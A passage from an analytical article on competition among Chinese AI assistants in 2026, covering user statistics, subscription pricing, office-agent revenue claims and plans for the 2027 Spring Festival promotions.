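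| Phone makers' assistants | Oppo's and Vivo's assistants | The phone offers help before the user asks | 783 million |

The totals add up to 1.97 billion, but China had 1.28 billion mobile internet users in June. If QuestMobile counted each person once in each row, at least 343 million people, more than a quarter of those users, must use more than one kind. The real number is probably much higher. This fits Pony Ma's view that people won't settle on one assistant for everything.

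Most of the holiday money went to AI-native apps, which have a smaller audience than phone makers' AI or AI inside existing apps but are growing faster than either. The audience for phone makers' AI grew 16.9 per cent in the year to September, while the audience for AI inside existing apps shrank 7.9 per cent in the year to June. Judged by growth, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had promoted the right kind of product. But the June figure came before most WeChat users could try Xiaowei.

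The phone makers' lead is weaker than it looks. Their total includes services such as Oppo's Xiaobu Suggestions (115 million users), which put suggestions on the screen unprompted, so a person can count as a user just by tapping a reminder. QuestMobile itself says people haven't yet learned to call on the phone's assistant when they need something. Phone makers still have to give people a reason to talk to an agent in the operating system, even if Sang Jitao is right about its power.

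### Is the gateway war nearly over?

On 3 November QuestMobile went further and said the gateway war was nearing its end. According to 金融界's *机构：AI应用“入口大战”接近尾声 豆包、DeepSeek甩开其他玩家* (2026), it thought two kinds of product were winning: independent apps that can meet a request by themselves, and system-level assistants that can complete a task. It said companies had shifted from competing mainly for new users to competing to get people to come back often.

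QuestMobile supported this with September figures for uses per person and time spent. Doubao and DeepSeek were far ahead of Yuanbao and Qwen in uses per person. The average user spent 132.5 minutes that month in Doubao and 136.7 in DeepSeek. Kimi, with 26.2 uses per person, was also far behind the two leaders, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), a summary that the site labels as AI-generated.

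These figures show that Doubao and DeepSeek have the most regular users, but not that apps able to complete tasks are winning. People open DeepSeek far more often than Qwen, even though DeepSeek has no marketplace or payment service of its own and Qwen can handle an order from the first request to the payment. QuestMobile would need to count orders to show who is winning the contest over where they go.

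The leaders' positions weren't settled either. Between June and September, Doubao's uses per person fell by 6.1 per cent and DeepSeek's rose by 5.8 per cent. If both changed at the same rates in the next quarter, DeepSeek would pass Doubao, with about 70 uses a month to Doubao's 68. One quarter is too short to support either a forecast or an announcement that the contest is ending.

Another reason for caution is that office AI is breaking up the pattern of three gateways, according to QuestMobile's October report, because people move between phones and computers and call on the same agent from several apps. The companies were also still launching new products. In late November, ByteDance released Xiaodou, a personal agent that brings together information from several apps, according to CFi.CN's *AI春晚启动叠加小豆APP上线 传媒板块迎双催化* (2026). Analysts cited there saw it as a competitor to Xiaowei, which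 Tencent hadn't fully released.

It is easier to accept the narrower claim that the holiday ended one stage of the contest, though that wouldn't mean anyone had won the next. Buying huge numbers of chatbot users with cash may well be over, and 杜 and 罗 suggested in July that the Spring Festival campaigns might have been the last big burst of it.

### Paid plans

In May, ByteDance listed monthly prices of 68, 200 and 500 yuan for Doubao in Apple's App Store, 每日新闻摘录 reported. The company planned to start the paid service in late June and kept a free version.

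At first the plan seemed to put people off. Yangcheng Evening News' *AI大模型竞争迎来下半场* (2026) reported that Doubao lost about 6 million monthly users in May, or 1.8 per cent, which it called the app's first such fall. The newspaper named the price announcement as the immediate cause. Any damage was temporary, as QuestMobile's count of Doubao users rose from 368 million in May to 419 million in September, by which time the paid version had come out.

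One subscriber to Doubao's cheapest plan brings in as much revenue as 38 of the shoppers in the earlier payback example, who each generate 1.8 yuan of commission a month. If just 1 per cent of Doubao's monthly users took that plan, they would pay about 3.4 billion yuan a year, more than Alibaba's announced voucher budget. ByteDance would still have to cover any app-store fees and computing costs, and the heavy users who need the most computing are the most likely to subscribe.

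This favors Doubao, the leader in February, because people who open an app 72 times a month are more likely to pay for it than people who occasionally use one to order takeaway. But Doubao's advantage comes mainly from its regular users, many of whom it had before the Gala.

### Office agents

The results in office software look different. Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users by early November, and ByteDance's Doubao Work had more than 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). Tencent put WorkBuddy's annualized revenue above $500 million. ByteDance said Doubao Work passed 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses within three months of launch.

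Tencent calculated WorkBuddy's annualized revenue by projecting seven days of sales over a full year, so 500 million dollars a year means sales of just under 10 million dollars in that week. Yicai Global says Tencent used the latest seven days, but 晚点LatePost's *字节阿里腾讯要为AI办公打10亿元广告，一线销售还在等订单* (2026) says it used the best seven. If LatePost is right, an ordinary week might bring in much less.

Sales staff who spoke to LatePost gave a less positive account than the announcements did. One at Tencent Cloud had sold only 100 to 200 WorkBuddy seats in eight months. At the list price of 198 yuan a month, 100 seats would bring in about 240,000 yuan a year, while a senior salesperson there may have an annual target of tens of millions of yuan. A salesperson at ByteDance's Volcano Engine had sold no Doubao Work contracts since August. One at Alibaba Cloud said most of their customers were still trying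 out Qwen Office.

A few salespeople's accounts can't disprove company-wide totals, especially when many customers may be signing up without a salesperson. But they are a reason to be careful with Tencent's separate claim that 60 per cent of China's 100 largest companies are WorkBuddy customers. Someone in the industry told LatePost that suppliers may count a company as a customer if its staff have used a few AI features without paying.

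Tencent did badly with Yuanbao in February but had a credible lead in office agents by November. Alibaba spent the most on the holiday but has published less about Qwen Office than its rivals have about their products. All three companies rely on software that people already used at work. ByteDance combined Doubao with Lark, its workplace platform, Tencent drew on WeChat's users, and Alibaba has DingTalk. A company with a popular workplace app would have had much the same advantage without the holiday giveaways.

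The holiday may also have pushed Tencent toward a product that people would pay for. Blue Whale News argues that Yuanbao proved it could attract users but not that it could earn money, and that WorkBuddy gained priority inside Tencent because it could do both. If so, February did shape the next contest, but by helping Tencent, which had lost the holiday one.

Leading the market for office AI wouldn't give a company the AI gateway. Businesses pay for WorkBuddy to write reports or analyze spreadsheets, which doesn't require it to choose a restaurant or other business for the user. It might become a gateway if employees began using it to book travel or order supplies, but the revenue figures don't show how many do.

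### Plans for the 2027 holiday

The next Lunar New Year falls on 6 February 2027. The state broadcaster has named Yu Lei director of the Spring Festival Gala, according to 钛媒体's *2027羊年央视春晚总导演为于蕾*, but the notice doesn't mention a technology partner. The organizers of a separate AI Spring Festival gala, also planned, have invited people to submit AI-made dramas, comic sketches and opera.

By early December 2026, none of the four companies appeared to have announced a consumer giveaway for the 2027 holiday, but it was too early to conclude much from that. Tencent and Baidu announced their 2026 giveaways 23 days before Lunar New Year, and ByteDance waited until a week before. The date 23 days before the 2027 holiday is 14 January.

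The companies plan to keep spending on promotion. LatePost reports that Alibaba has set aside about 400 million yuan to advertise Qwen Office in the first half of 2027 and that ByteDance has a similar budget for Doubao Work. With Tencent's WorkBuddy, the total is more than 1 billion yuan. That is less than a quarter of the 4.5 billion yuan announced for the 2026 holiday, and it is spread over six months, but it excludes any promotion of the consumer apps.

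Alibaba has also kept making near-free offers. During the Singles' Day sales in November, the head of Qwen Office appeared on a popular shopping livestream and sold monthly passes, normally 28 yuan, for 0.01 yuan each. People bought 100,000 in half an hour, for a total of about 1,000 yuan.

If Tencent runs another red packet campaign, it could use Xiaowei to avoid two of the mistakes it made with Yuanbao. People wouldn't have to install another app, and Tencent could pay them only after they had ordered something through the assistant, much as it made people link a bank card in 2014. Tencent would first have to make Xiaowei available to everyone. GeekPark thinks the company still hasn't found an AI feature that spreads the way red packets did.
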